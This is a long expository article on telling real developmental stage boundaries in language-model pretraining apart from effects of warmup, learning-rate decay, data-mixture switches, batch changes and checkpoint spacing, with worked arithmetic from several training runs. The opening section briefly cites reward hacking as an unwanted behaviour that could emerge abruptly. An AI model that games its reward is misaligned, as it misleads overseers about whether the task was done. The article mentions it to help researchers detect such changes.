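# Telling developmental transitions in language model pretraining apart from the effects of learning-rate schedules and data changes

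## What a stage boundary is and how a large training run is scheduled

Pretraining is the long first phase of making a large language model, in which a neural network starts from random numbers and learns to predict text from a corpus that now runs to tens of trillions of words and word fragments. The people running it track its progress with a few curves, mainly the model's prediction error. Most of the time these curves are smooth, but sometimes they bend, as when the error falls quickly after a long slow decline, or an ability missing from one saved copy of the model appears in the next. Researchers who study how models develop interpret some of these bends as stage boundaries, points at which a measure passes from one regime to another. But during the run, the trainers also raise and lower the size of the updates, swap the data, lengthen the texts and restart after failures, and any of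 these can bend a curve too.

The difference also matters for safety. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that if abilities can form abruptly during training, so can unwanted behaviour. Their example is reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task its makers intended. Anyone trying to catch such a change has to choose which saved copies of the model to test, and will test the wrong ones if they rely on a boundary that only marks a change in the training data.

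### The parts of a training run

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts it to put more probability on the token that really came next. The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss,

$$L(w) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_w(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}),$$

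where $w$ stands for the model's weights (its adjustable numbers), $t_i$ for the $i$-th token and $N$ for the number of predictions. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. A loss of 0.88 nats means that the model gives the right token a probability of about 41%, taking the geometric average, because $e^{-0.88}\approx 0.41$. At 1.10 nats the figure is 33%.

In each training step, the software runs the model on a batch of text, computes the gradient (the direction in which changing the weights would raise the loss fastest) and moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. The learning rate sets the size of that move. For the 375-billion-parameter model in the K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), a batch held 4,096 sequences of 8,192 tokens, or 33.6 million tokens, and 450,000 steps came to 15.1 trillion tokens. Trainers give the time of an event in either steps or tokens.

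Hardly anyone updates weights with the raw gradient. The most common optimiser, Adam, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. It moves the weight by the learning rate times the average gradient, divided by the square root of the average squared gradient. The size of a step therefore depends much more on the learning rate than on how steep the loss is. Some recent runs use another optimiser, Muon, for most of the weight matrices.

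A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights, usually with the optimiser's running averages, from which training can resume. The K2 Team saved one about every 250 steps, but to limit storage they usually kept only one per 5,000 steps for evaluation. For the largest model, this leaves gaps of 168 billion tokens, so researchers can't use the kept checkpoints to date a change more precisely than that. The gap at the start is often the worst. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, note that the first public checkpoint of the OLMo models comes after 4 billion tokens. That is probably too late to see the formation of induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict what followed it.

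### One run from start to finish

Soofi S, an open German and English model with 31.6 billion parameters, is a good example because *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) lists the length and learning rate of every phase.

They began with warmup, the opening steps in which the learning rate rises to its peak. In the usual linear form, with $\eta_t$ the learning rate at step $t$ and $T_w$ the last step of warmup,

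$$\eta_t = \eta_{\max}\,\frac{t}{T_w}, \qquad t \le T_w.$$

The peak learning rate was $10^{-3}$, and the warmup took 254 steps, or 6.4 billion tokens. That is about 0.02% of all steps, below the usual range of 0.1% to 0.5% given in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024). Warmup lengths vary widely. DeepSeek, in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), warmed up for 2,000 steps with batches of 100.6 million tokens, or about 200 billion tokens in total. Longer warmup makes training more stable but slows early progress. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) measures this tradeoff over 33 combinations of model size and peak learning rate.

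What follows warmup depends on the schedule, the planned course of the learning rate. For years the standard choice was a cosine, which starts to fall as soon as warmup ends and reaches its minimum at the final step $T$:

$$\eta_t = \eta_{\min} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\eta_{\max}-\eta_{\min})\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi (t-T_w)}{T-T_w}\right), \qquad t > T_w.$$

The drawback is that $T$ has to be fixed in advance. Hu, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *MiniCPM*, trained a small model for four different lengths and each time got the lowest loss from the cosine that ended exactly with the run; shorter and longer ones did worse. They proposed the warmup-stable-decay schedule (WSD) instead, which keeps the learning rate at its peak until a step $T_d$ and only then lowers it:

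$$\eta_t = \begin{cases} \eta_{\max}\,t/T_w & t \le T_w\\[2pt] \eta_{\max} & T_w < t \le T_d\\[2pt] \eta_{\min}+(\eta_{\max}-\eta_{\min})\,f\!\left(\dfrac{t-T_d}{T-T_d}\right) & T_d < t \le T \end{cases}$$

Here $f$ is any function that falls from 1 to 0. Trainers can start the decay whenever they decide to finish. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Xing and colleagues, 2026) gives this flexibility as the reason large projects have adopted the schedule. The learning rate often stays constant for weeks or months.

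The choice of $f$ affects how abrupt a change the decay leaves in the record. A quarter of the way through the decay, a linear form, $f(x)=1-x$, has covered a quarter of the drop in learning rate, a cosine form only 15%, and the square-root form, $f(x)=1-\sqrt{x}$, half. A cosine decay that spans the whole run still affects the loss, but it leaves no abrupt change, so the effect can't be tied to a particular point in training.

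Droste and colleagues used WSD, holding the learning rate at $10^{-3}$ for 20 trillion tokens and then lowering it to $10^{-5}$ over 5 trillion with a square-root decay. This decay is longer than necessary, at least at small scale, where Hu and colleagues found that decaying over 10% of the tokens was enough but 2.5% was too short.

The team also changed the data at the step where the decay began. This started midtraining, a late part of pretraining that uses a smaller and more valuable mixture. Here the mixture was selected web text, code, mathematics, reasoning and instructions, with more German. Benchmark scores or loss (described only as "the slope" in the report) were still changing quickly when the decay ended, so the team added 1.58 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate of $10^{-5}$. They also tried a final decay to zero, but discarded its checkpoints because they saw no clear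 gain on benchmarks.

The final phase was context extension, which trains the model on longer sequences so that it can use longer inputs. Sequence length rose from 8,192 to 1,048,576 tokens for 2,000 steps, with a new 100-step warmup and double the batch size. The whole run lasted from March to May 2026 and took about 253,000 GPU-hours. Repeating it with one thing changed, to separate the effects of the different changes, would take much of that compute again.

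### Why the dates coincide

The loss curve of Soofi S has one clear bend, a sharp drop at 20 trillion tokens. Droste and colleagues attribute it to the new data and add that it tracks the decay of the learning rate. Both changes came at the same step, and either alone could have caused a drop, so we can't tell from the curve how much each contributed. Wen (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, describes the same shape as typical of WSD, with the loss staying high while the learning rate is constant and falling sharply once the rate decays. Switching to more predictable text also lowers the loss, even if the model has not changed, because the loss depends on both the text and the model.

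Trainers deliberately time the learning-rate decay to coincide with a change in data, so that the model sees the best data while it settles. The survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Hunyuan-Large's decay ran on the best 5% of the pretraining tokens. In the run described in *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the decay started together with a phase of advanced knowledge and reasoning data, and the learning rate later warmed up twice more as the context lengthened. In *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), the decay spans exactly the last of three data phases.

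| Run | Warmup | Decay of the learning rate | What else changed as the decay began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soofi S (Droste and colleagues) | 254 steps | 5 trillion tokens, after 20 trillion | Data mixture |
| *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* | 2,000 steps | 28 to 40 trillion tokens | Image encoder, frozen until then, began to train; context grew to 1 million tokens halfway through |
| *K2-Horizon*, largest model | 4,500 steps | First 1.1 trillion tokens of midtraining | Data, context length, a new warmup, a start from averaged checkpoints |
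| *Mellum2 Technical Report* | 2,000 steps | Last 15% of steps | Data mixture |

Some training runs do not change the learning rate and the data together, which makes the effects of the two easier to separate. The Mellum2 team kept the learning rate at its peak through the first two data phases, so a bend at the boundary between those phases cannot come from decay. In *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), the context extension continues from the end of the decay with no new warmup, so warmup cannot explain a change at that point. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) warns that the stages of its schedule do not directly correspond to the stages of its data, although in that run, too, the decay started with the reasoning data.

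Stage boundaries also occur at points other than learning-rate decay. The K2 Team trained their largest model in two phases. Between the phases, they changed the data mixture, discarded the optimiser's running averages and warmed the learning rate up again over 1,000 steps. The loss averaged 0.88 over the last 2,000 steps of the first phase and 1.10 over the first 100 steps of the second. Most of this increase is probably due to the change in text rather than the model getting worse, because the learning rate stayed at or below a tenth of its peak during those 100 steps and the weights had little chance to move. The team caution that the two loss levels are not directly comparable.

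### Intrinsic, imposed and schedule-dependent changes

A "stage" can be a period of training planned in advance, as in training reports, or one identified from measurements, as in developmental research. For example, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, divided the training of a 3-million-parameter language model into five stages at the plateaus of a curve that describes the geometry of the loss around the current weights. A planned stage has a boundary by definition, but researchers who identify a stage from measurements need to argue that its boundary reflects a change in the model's development rather than in the learning-rate schedule or the data.

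That argument depends on what happens when someone changes the schedule. A curve may bend near an imposed event, meaning a restart or a dated change the trainers make to the learning rate, batch size, data, context length or optimiser. The relevant comparison is with the same run when that event is moved to another date or left out.

If the change still occurs, even at a different point in training, it is an intrinsic transition. The standard candidate is the formation of induction heads, which Olsson and colleagues saw early in training in language models of every size they studied, except those with only one layer.

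A change is imposed if the bend moves with the event and vanishes without it, and the model has learned nothing different. The jump in the K2 loss looks imposed. Running the last checkpoint of the old phase on text from the new mixture would test this without further training, since any part of the jump that appears there comes from the text. Learning-rate schedules can also cause imposed changes. In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) cut warmup to 16 steps and got a plateau in the loss near the end of warmup in every setting they tried.

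The remaining case is a schedule-dependent transition, in which removing the event removes the bend and also leaves the model without something it would otherwise have learned. Examples would be a skill that develops only once the learning rate is low, or one that only the midtraining data can teach. This kind of transition can look exactly like an imposed change in the loss curve, so telling them apart requires testing what the model can do or examining its internals.

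These labels hold only for the range of schedules tested. Aoyama and colleagues trained small models with fixed context lengths from 4 to 2,048 tokens. At 16 tokens and below, induction heads did not form within the billion tokens of training. So even induction-head formation, the standard candidate for an intrinsic transition, depends on a setting that trainers choose, although every large run uses a context far longer than 16 tokens.

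### Why timing does not settle it

Comparing the date of a bend with the dates of imposed events cannot replace an experiment. A bend that coincides with an imposed event was not necessarily caused by it, and a bend that appears when nothing was imposed did not necessarily come from the model.

An intrinsic transition can land on an imposed event because trainers' settings move it. Aoyama and colleagues fitted the number of steps $U$ at which induction heads emerge to the batch size $B$ (in sequences) and the context length $C$ (in tokens):

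$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}.$$

Model size did not significantly improve the prediction, and the predicted and observed token counts at the transition correlated at 0.986 for models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. By this formula, doubling the batch size makes the same transition occur after 23% fewer steps but 55% more tokens.

For the K2 Team's batch size and context length, the formula puts the transition at about step 100, early in a warmup of 4,500 steps. The transition probably happens later, because their batches are more than ten times larger than any in the fit and the formula has no term for the learning rate, which at step 100 was roughly 2% of its peak. Weights that move a fiftieth as far per step are unlikely to reach the transition in the same number of steps. A long warmup may therefore delay an intrinsic transition until the learning rate is high enough,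 and the bend could then be mistaken for an effect of the rising learning rate.

The rule fails in the other direction because imposed events affect training long after they occur. After the data switch in the K2 run, the loss fell from 1.10 to 1.01 over 50,000 steps, or 1.7 trillion tokens, and had reached 0.98 by the end of the phase. A skill that the new mixture teaches could appear at any point during that decline, even hundreds of billions of tokens after the switch, when the trainers were changing nothing.

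## Listing the imposed events and choosing the clock and the loss

The timing of a bend in a training curve can't alone show what caused it, so anyone judging a run should first identify the possible causes. This means listing every imposed event with its step, token count, duration and the trainers' reason for it. A later experiment could move or leave out any of these events. The list also shows which events happened at the same time.

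### What belongs on the list

Most training reports give little beyond the planned schedule. An exception is the retrospective on a 32-billion-parameter model from Marin, a project that trains language models in public. It lists many events, few of which would appear in a plan written before the run. At step 18,500 the project had fewer chips available and cut the batch from 33.6 to 31.5 million tokens so that it would divide evenly among three groups of chips instead of four. It restored the old size at step 21,010. Around step 56,400 the team tightened the limit on gradient size to prevent loss spikes, and around step 72,200 it added a limit on unusually large updates, which it then accidentally switched off for a few thousand steps. At step 80,000 it added normalisation inside the attention layers and warmed the learning rate up again over 1,000 steps. The learning-rate decay began at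 step 160,000 together with a new data mixture, and the team added a dataset of Python code at about step 174,000.

A step number doesn't always identify a single checkpoint either. Marin continued from step 80,000 with a rebuilt optimiser state, then with a different optimiser, and finally with the new attention layers, so "step 81,000" could mean any of several models. The list needs to record each event's branch.

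A change in batch size is an imposed event even when the learning rate stays constant. In the theory of Zhou and colleagues, discussed earlier, the noise in the updates is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, so a larger batch acts much like a lower learning rate. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a 400-billion-parameter model whose batch grew from 12,288 to 16,384 sequences after 4.9 trillion tokens, to improve throughput. According to the theory, this reduced the noise as much as cutting the learning rate by a quarter would have. In an earlier run, Marin tripled the batch size of an 8-billion-parameter model and raised the learning rate by a factor of 1.7 at about the same time, so the ratio of learning rate to batch size still fell by 43%. The theory assumes a simpler optimiser than Adam, so these figures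 are only a guide to which events deserve attention.

Batch size should be listed in tokens. The trainers of *Apertus 1.5* (2026) halved the number of sequences per batch but kept the number of tokens the same, which would look like an imposed event if batch size were listed in sequences. Each model size also needs its own list. In *Apertus* (2025), the 8-billion-parameter model skipped the second data stage, moving from the first to the third after 7 trillion tokens.

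Some events change the noise in a curve more than its level. Just before their third data phase, Sirovatka and colleagues added a buffer that mixes pieces of long documents more thoroughly across batches. The step-to-step variance of the loss fell by a factor of 2.4. On a plot, this could look like a model settling into a more stable stage. The team cautions that the new data make a direct comparison difficult.

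The list should also include changes to the measurement. During the 8-billion-parameter run, Marin began to evaluate a running average of the weights, but at first had the averaging backwards, so the scores were close to those of the unaveraged model. Once this was fixed, the average scored about 0.015 bits per byte better on one set of web text. A correction like that puts a step in the evaluation curve without any change in training.

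The reason for each event matters because events are sometimes imposed in response to the curve itself. *Gaperon* (2025) tracked benchmark scores and changed the learning rate or the data whenever progress stalled, with each learning-rate cut being a factor of $\sqrt{10}$. In such a run, imposed events follow plateaus by design, so any later improvement will look like the effect of the event, even if the plateau was about to end anyway.

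### Working the list for MiniLingua

In *MiniLingua* (2025), Aksenova, Zverkov and colleagues describe a one-billion-parameter model for 13 European languages. They trained it for 715,000 steps with batches of 2 million tokens. If "2 million" means $2^{21}$, the total is 1.50 trillion tokens, which matches the figure in the paper. On that reading the list is:

| Step | Tokens so far | Imposed event | Duration | Reason given |
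|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Warmup to a learning rate of 0.0025 | 6,000 steps | Part of the schedule |
| 46,000 | 96 billion | Learning rate cut to 0.0005 | No gradual change described | Progress was slowing |
| 643,500 | 1.35 trillion | Linear decay to zero | 71,500 steps | Part of the schedule |
| 643,500 | 1.35 trillion | High-quality data raised to 30% of the mixture | 71,500 steps | Best result in trial runs |

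Aksenova and colleagues describe a warmup stage, a stable stage of 40,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0025, and a decay stage in the final 10% of the run. The stable stage covers less than 6% of training. The next 597,500 steps, or 84%, ran at 0.0005 and belong to no named stage, so a reader could easily think the decay stage began at step 46,000, when the learning rate was cut to 0.0005. (If the 40,000 steps include the warmup, the cut came at step 40,000.) Elsewhere the paper gives the stable learning rate as $5\times10^{-5}$. This is probably a misprint, because the team's trials included $5\times10^{-4}$ but not $5\times10^{-5}$.

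The loss drops sharply during the decay stage, and Aksenova and colleagues credit this to the high-quality data. But the learning rate began to fall at the same step, so, as with Soofi S, the loss curve alone can't show that the data rather than the learning-rate decay caused the drop.

It could support part of the claim. The decay is linear, so after 715 steps the learning rate is still at 99% of its previous value. A drop within those first few hundred steps would almost certainly come from the data. Over the remaining 70,000 steps, the data and the learning-rate decay act together.

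The team's trial runs show that the data had some effect. All of them used the one-billion-parameter model and varied the data mixture in the decay stage. The test loss was 2.30 with 10% high-quality data and 2.16 with 30%. Both runs combined the extra data with the decay, so comparing them measures the effect of the share of high-quality data but not how far decay alone would have lowered the loss. Measuring the effect of decay alone requires a crossed design, such as the four runs in *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), described in the section on late data changes.

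### Four clocks

The horizontal axis can create a bend or remove one. Steps and tokens are the usual choices, and many plots use the logarithm of steps to make room for early training. A fourth clock is the cumulative learning rate,

$$S(t)=\sum_{\tau=1}^{t}\eta_\tau .$$

Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, explain why the sum of the learning rates over all steps is a natural measure of progress. When the learning rate is small, gradient descent approximates a continuous movement downhill, and each step advances that movement by a time equal to the learning rate. Two runs with the same sum should therefore have progressed about equally far. In their experiments, such runs ended with similar losses, although a clear difference remained.

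MiniLingua shows how much the choice of clock matters. Its warmup adds $\tfrac12 \times 0.0025 \times 6{,}000 = 7.5$ to the summed learning rate, the phase at 0.0025 adds 100, the phase at 0.0005 adds 299 and the decay adds 18. The batch size was constant, so the number of tokens is proportional to the number of steps.

| Phase | Share of the axis in steps or tokens | In log steps | In cumulative learning rate |
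|---|---|---|---|
| Warmup | 0.8% | 64.5% | 1.8% |
| Constant at 0.0025 | 5.6% | 15.1% | 23.6% |
| Constant at 0.0005 | 83.6% | 19.6% | 70.4% |
| Decay to zero | 10.0% | 0.8% | 4.2% |

The final drop in the loss slopes across a tenth of the plot on the first clock and is nearly vertical on the second.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the loss fell by 0.001 nats for every unit of cumulative learning rate. In the 10,000 steps before the learning-rate cut at step 46,000, the cumulative learning rate grows by 25 and the loss falls by 0.025 nats. In the 10,000 steps after the cut, they change by only 5 and 0.005 nats. The loss is now falling at a fifth of its former speed per step, which looks like the start of a plateau when loss is plotted against steps, but the plot against cumulative learning rate is still a straight line.

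Real curves are less tidy because lowering the learning rate also causes an extra drop in the loss. Luo and colleagues found that after an abrupt cut, this drop is spread over the following steps. Changing the clock corrects for the slower movement but not for the extra drop, so the loss laws in a later section add a separate term for it.

The logarithmic clock also distorts the curve by making a steady decline look abrupt. If a loss falls by 0.0001 nats at every step, it falls by 0.009 nats between steps 10 and 100, by 0.09 between 100 and 1,000, and by 0.9 between 1,000 and 10,000. These three intervals have equal width on a logarithmic axis, so the plot shows a long plateau followed by a steep drop.

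Step count and token count stop being proportional when the batch size changes. When Marin tripled its batch size, a loss falling at a steady rate per token would have started falling three times as fast per step. Neither count is the right clock in general, and induction heads don't form at a fixed value of either. Aoyama and colleagues therefore rearrange their formula into a combined clock, token-weighted updates, $U B^{0.37} C^{0.62}$. On this clock, induction heads form at about 574,000 in every configuration. The exponents were fitted to that one transition, though, so there is no reason to expect the same clock to work for others.

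It is possible to use clocks based on the weights themselves. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) studies BERT, a model that fills in masked words, and an abrupt change in which its attention begins to follow the grammar of the sentence. To check that the change was not caused by longer optimiser steps, the researchers plotted it again against the size of the weights, their distance from the starting point and the length of the path they had travelled,

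$$\sum_{i=1}^{t}\lVert w_i-w_{i-1}\rVert .$$

The change stayed abrupt on every clock, though the path length is approximate because it adds up straight lines between saved checkpoints. This is decent evidence against a change in step size, which was already unlikely because the warmup had ended well before and the learning rate was falling smoothly. It doesn't rule out a change of data, since a data switch at a single step makes the training loss jump on any clock.

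### What the training loss does when the data change

Trainers compute the training loss on whatever text the model is reading at the time. Suppose domain $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of the tokens and the model's average loss on it is $L_i$. The training loss is then $\sum_i p_i L_i$. If the trainers change the shares to $q_i$, it jumps at once by

$$\Delta L=\sum_i (q_i-p_i)\,L_i ,$$

while the weights stay exactly as they were.

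A model with losses of 2.6 nats on web text, 1.0 on code and 1.6 on mathematics has a training loss of 2.31 nats on a mixture of 80% web, 15% code and 5% mathematics. If the mixture changes to 50% web, 30% code and 20% mathematics, the training loss falls by 0.39 nats to 1.92 before any training step on the new mixture.

As training continues, the losses $L_i$ change to new values $L_i'$, and the total change splits into two parts:

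$$\sum_i q_i L_i' - \sum_i p_i L_i = \underbrace{\sum_i (q_i-p_i)L_i}_{\text{change of text}} + \underbrace{\sum_i q_i (L_i'-L_i)}_{\text{change in the model}} .$$

Suppose that several thousand steps later the loss has fallen to 0.9 on code and 1.4 on mathematics, but has risen slightly to 2.62 on web text. The training loss is now 1.86. Of the 0.45 nat fall, 0.39 comes from the change in training text and only 0.06 from changes in the model. The training curve also does not show that the model got worse at web text.

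The same arithmetic might apply to the MiniLingua trials. If the test text followed each run's own mixture, going from 10% to 30% high-quality data would lower the test loss by 0.2 times the difference in loss between web text and high-quality text. A difference of 0.7 nats would then account for the whole improvement from 2.30 to 2.16, even if the two models were equally good. A fixed test set would rule this out. Aksenova and colleagues probably used one, but they don't describe it.

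The remedy is to set aside fixed text from each domain before training and plot the loss on each domain separately. These plots show the second part of the equation directly, without the first.

Marin needed such a check near step 190,000 of its first attempt at a decay for the 32-billion-parameter model, when the training loss shifted to a new level and stayed there. The team had not changed the mixture, but the loss on held-out text did not move, so they concluded that the data had changed. To save memory, their software picked training examples by stepping through the dataset at a fixed stride, and some strides put related text in neighbouring batches. Marin went back to step 160,000 and repeated the decay with a better shuffle and cleaner mathematics data, and the shift did not recur. Data order therefore belongs on the event list, even if nobody meant to change it.

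Loss on held-out text can also mislead. In the 8-billion-parameter run, Marin briefly lowered the learning rate at regular intervals to check the model's progress, and at step 200,000 it doubled the length of these periods. The loss then fell on Wikipedia and several web collections but rose on text from Twitter, 4chan and Reddit. It rose because some of the test sets had a space at the end of each text, which the training data did not have. The longer decay made the model more confident that no space belonged there, which increased its loss. Someone looking only at the losses could conclude that the model was becoming more formal. Catching this kind of mistake requires several held-out sets and a check of their formatting.

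Leaked test items can also distort scores, sometimes by lowering them. The first decay of the 32-billion-parameter model included test questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in a different format from the one Marin used for evaluation. The model scored about 22 points below the weakest comparison model because it had learned the other format.

Using fixed held-out text also does not control for the learning rate, because the loss on that text falls during decay just as the training loss does. It can therefore rule out a change in the text being measured as the explanation for a drop like MiniLingua's, but experiments are needed to test whether learning-rate decay caused the drop.

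### Checkpoint spacing and smoothing

Researchers can measure the training loss at every step, but they can test abilities and examine internals only at saved checkpoints. If checkpoints are $s$ steps apart and a change takes $d$ steps, with $d$ smaller than $s$, the chance that the whole change falls between two checkpoints is $1-d/s$. With checkpoints every 20,000 steps, a gradual change lasting 5,000 steps has a 75% chance of looking like a single jump. An ability that disappears for 5,000 steps and then returns has the same chance of being missed entirely.

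The spacing between checkpoints can also change during a run. Marin kept a checkpoint of its 8-billion-parameter model every 20,000 steps, which meant every 84 billion tokens at first, every 252 billion after the batch tripled and every 336 billion in the last decay. A change that takes 150 billion tokens would always include at least one checkpoint in the first period, so it would look gradual. It would have a 40% chance of falling between two checkpoints and looking abrupt in the second period, and a 55% chance in the last. Late transitions in such a run would therefore tend to look more sudden than early ones even if they all took equally long.

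Widely spaced checkpoints can make separate changes appear simultaneous. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, the ordinary BERT model's use of short and long stretches of surrounding text seems to improve all at once. When the researchers suppressed the grammatical attention pattern, the improvements came one after another, beginning with the longest stretches. They point out that the ordinary model changes later in training, when checkpoints are further apart, so its improvements may also have come in sequence.

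Spacing checkpoints by ratio helps locate early transitions. Aoyama and colleagues saved one every million tokens up to 10 million, every 10 million up to 100 million and every 100 million up to a billion, so 30 checkpoints covered the whole run. This spacing is less precise later in training, where they could place a transition at around 500 million tokens only to within about 100 million. Large runs also need checkpoints just before and after each event on the list. If those are missing, it may still be possible to repeat training from the last checkpoint before the change, on the same data, and save more often. This takes only the compute needed to retrain that interval.

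Smoothing can hide brief changes in the loss curve, just as sparse checkpoints can in other measures. The MiniLingua plot averages the loss over 100 steps, so a one-step spike of 2 nats appears as a bump of 0.02 nats, and a sudden jump becomes a 100-step ramp. That is harmless next to a decay of 71,500 steps, but a window of several thousand steps would blur the immediate jump that distinguishes a change of text from a change in the model. Sirovatka and colleagues plotted every step of their run without smoothing and marked the batch increase and the data switches on the curve, so readers can check for such a jump.

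## Warmup and the plateaus of early training

Warmup is usually the first change imposed by the training schedule, and it happens while the loss is falling fastest. A plateau in this period could mean that the model has learned one thing and not yet begun to learn the next, or that the learning rate rose too fast for training to stay stable. The highest stable learning rate depends on how strongly the loss curves around the model's current weights.

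### The stability limit

Take a loss with a single weight, $L(w)=\tfrac12 h w^2$, where $h$ is the curvature and the minimum lies at zero. The gradient is $hw$, so one step of gradient descent gives

$$w_{t+1} = w_t-\eta h w_t = (1-\eta h)\,w_t .$$

Each step multiplies the error by $1-\eta h$. The error shrinks only if this factor lies between $-1$ and $1$, which requires $\eta<2/h$. With $h=100$, a learning rate of 0.005 halves the error at every step, and 0.01 removes it in one step. At 0.019, the weight overshoots to the other side of the minimum and the error shrinks by only 10% per step. At 0.021, it overshoots further each time, and after 50 steps the error is more than 100 times its original size.

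For a network with many weights, the curvature is a matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian. Close to the current weights, each eigenvector behaves like a separate one-weight problem, with its eigenvalue as $h$. The direction with the largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness $\lambda$, becomes unstable first, so the limit for the whole network is $\eta<2/\lambda$.

Momentum, the running average of gradients that Adam also uses, raises the limit. In the derivation in *Beyond Quadratic Loss* (2026), the error $e_t$ along one direction follows

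$$e_{t+1}=\left[1+\beta_1-\eta(1-\beta_1)h\right]e_t-\beta_1 e_{t-1},$$

where $\beta_1$ is the share of the old average kept at each step. Exactly at the limit the error flips sign every step without growing, so $e_{t+1}=e_{t-1}=-e_t$. Substituting this gives $\eta h=(2+2\beta_1)/(1-\beta_1)$, which is 38 for the common choice $\beta_1=0.9$.

Adam divides by the root of the average squared gradient, which effectively rescales the axes, so the relevant curvature is measured after rescaling. If $P$ is the diagonal matrix of these divisors, the preconditioned sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of $P^{-1/2}HP^{-1/2}$, and the limit becomes $38/\eta$.

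The argument isn't exact for Adam, because $P$ changes at every step. *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) tested it on image classifiers, computing each gradient from the whole dataset. The preconditioned sharpness rose to the predicted limit and stayed there for every learning rate and set of averaging constants tested. Smaller batches lower the limit, so 38 is only a rough guide. Weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, barely changes the limit. It replaces $2/\eta$ with $2/\eta-\gamma$, which is 1,999.9 instead of 2,000 for a learning rate of 0.001 and a typical decay strength $\gamma$ of 0.1.

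Training usually continues after the limit is crossed. Kalra and Barkeshli (2024), in *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?*, describe how the weights swing ever more widely along the sharpest direction and the loss jumps, until the swings carry the model into a flatter region where the same learning rate is stable again. With Adam, the large gradients from the jump stay in the average of squared gradients and keep the steps small for some time afterwards. On a loss curve this would be a spike followed by a plateau.

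### Cutting warmup to 16 steps

Zhou and colleagues deliberately induced such plateaus with the 16-step warmup mentioned earlier. They trained LLaMA-2-type models with 93 million and 170 million parameters on educational web text, in batches of 7.8 million tokens. They held the learning rate constant after warmup and tested five peak rates, doubling from $2^{-11}$ (about 0.0005) to $2^{-7}$ (about 0.008). At all five, the loss fell quickly and then flattened as warmup ended, and the spikes were larger at higher peak rates.

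They explain the flattening with a bound on how much one step changes the loss. If the preconditioned sharpness stays below $\Lambda$ along the step, then for gradient descent with a fixed preconditioner $M$ (the inverse of $P$ above),

$$L(w_{t+1})-L(w_t)\le-\eta\left(1-\tfrac12\eta\Lambda\right)\nabla L^{\top}M\,\nabla L .$$

As $\eta$ approaches $2/\Lambda$, the bracket goes to zero and so does the guaranteed improvement. The loss may therefore plateau near this limit, but it doesn't have to, since it may fall by more than the guaranteed amount.

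The largest eigenvalues of the Hessian were high after the first update and then dropped steeply. The loss along a random direction through the weights also became flatter as training went on. The same drop appeared in a GPT-2 model, in models of 270 million and 530 million parameters, and with two other optimisers. This would explain why the trouble is confined to the start, as a learning rate that is too high for the first few steps can be safe later. (Spikes much later in training have other causes as well, which a later section covers.)

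The lingering effect of Adam's average of squared gradients can't fully explain the plateaus, because Zhou and colleagues saw the same spikes and plateaus with Muon, which keeps no such average for the matrices it updates.

Every run in their main experiment had a 16-step warmup, so a plateau that follows the end of warmup would look the same as one that comes around step 16 under any schedule. In a further experiment, they fixed the peak learning rate at $2^{-7}$ and varied warmup from 32 to 1,024 steps. Shorter warmups made loss spikes more likely. This is good evidence that the schedule causes the instability, but weaker evidence about the plateaus, because their description of the result mentions only spikes.

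A second weakness is that they tracked the ordinary sharpness, while Adam's stability depends on the preconditioned sharpness. Kalra and Barkeshli measured both in small image classifiers and found that the ordinary sharpness was far below its limit even during instabilities. The preconditioned sharpness started between about $10^5$ and $10^6$, because some gradients are close to zero at the first step and Adam divides by them. It then fell early in training, so the account holds for preconditioned sharpness too. With a limit of $38/\eta$, the largest stable learning rate is about 0.0004 at a sharpness of $10^5$ and 0.00004 at $10^6$, so jumping straight to 0.001 would be unstable in either case.

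### Sharpness falls first and rises later

Zhou and colleagues present their result as contrary to earlier work, such as that of Cohen and colleagues, in which sharpness rises during training. This rise is usually called progressive sharpening. Most of the conflict disappears once the measurements cover the whole run.

In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics of LLMs*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) tracked the preconditioned sharpness of models with about 100 million parameters through a complete WSD schedule. The sharpness fell during warmup as the rising learning rate lowered the limit, stayed at the limit while the learning rate was constant, and rose again during the decay.

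Finding the Hessian's largest eigenvalue takes a lot of compute for big models, so they also used the critical sharpness, which takes less. At a checkpoint, they took the optimiser's next update and searched for the smallest learning rate $\eta_c$ at which that update would raise the loss. The critical sharpness is $2/\eta_c$, and finding it takes five or six evaluations of the loss. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, it dropped rapidly early on and then rose throughout pretraining and midtraining.

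The OLMo 2 figures are good for trends but not for exact levels. The public checkpoints came without optimiser states, so Kalra and colleagues rebuilt those states over 100 steps with the weights fixed, and their batches were one-sixtieth of the original size. They also measured the midtraining checkpoints on the midtraining data, so a difference in level between pretraining and midtraining could come from the change in data.

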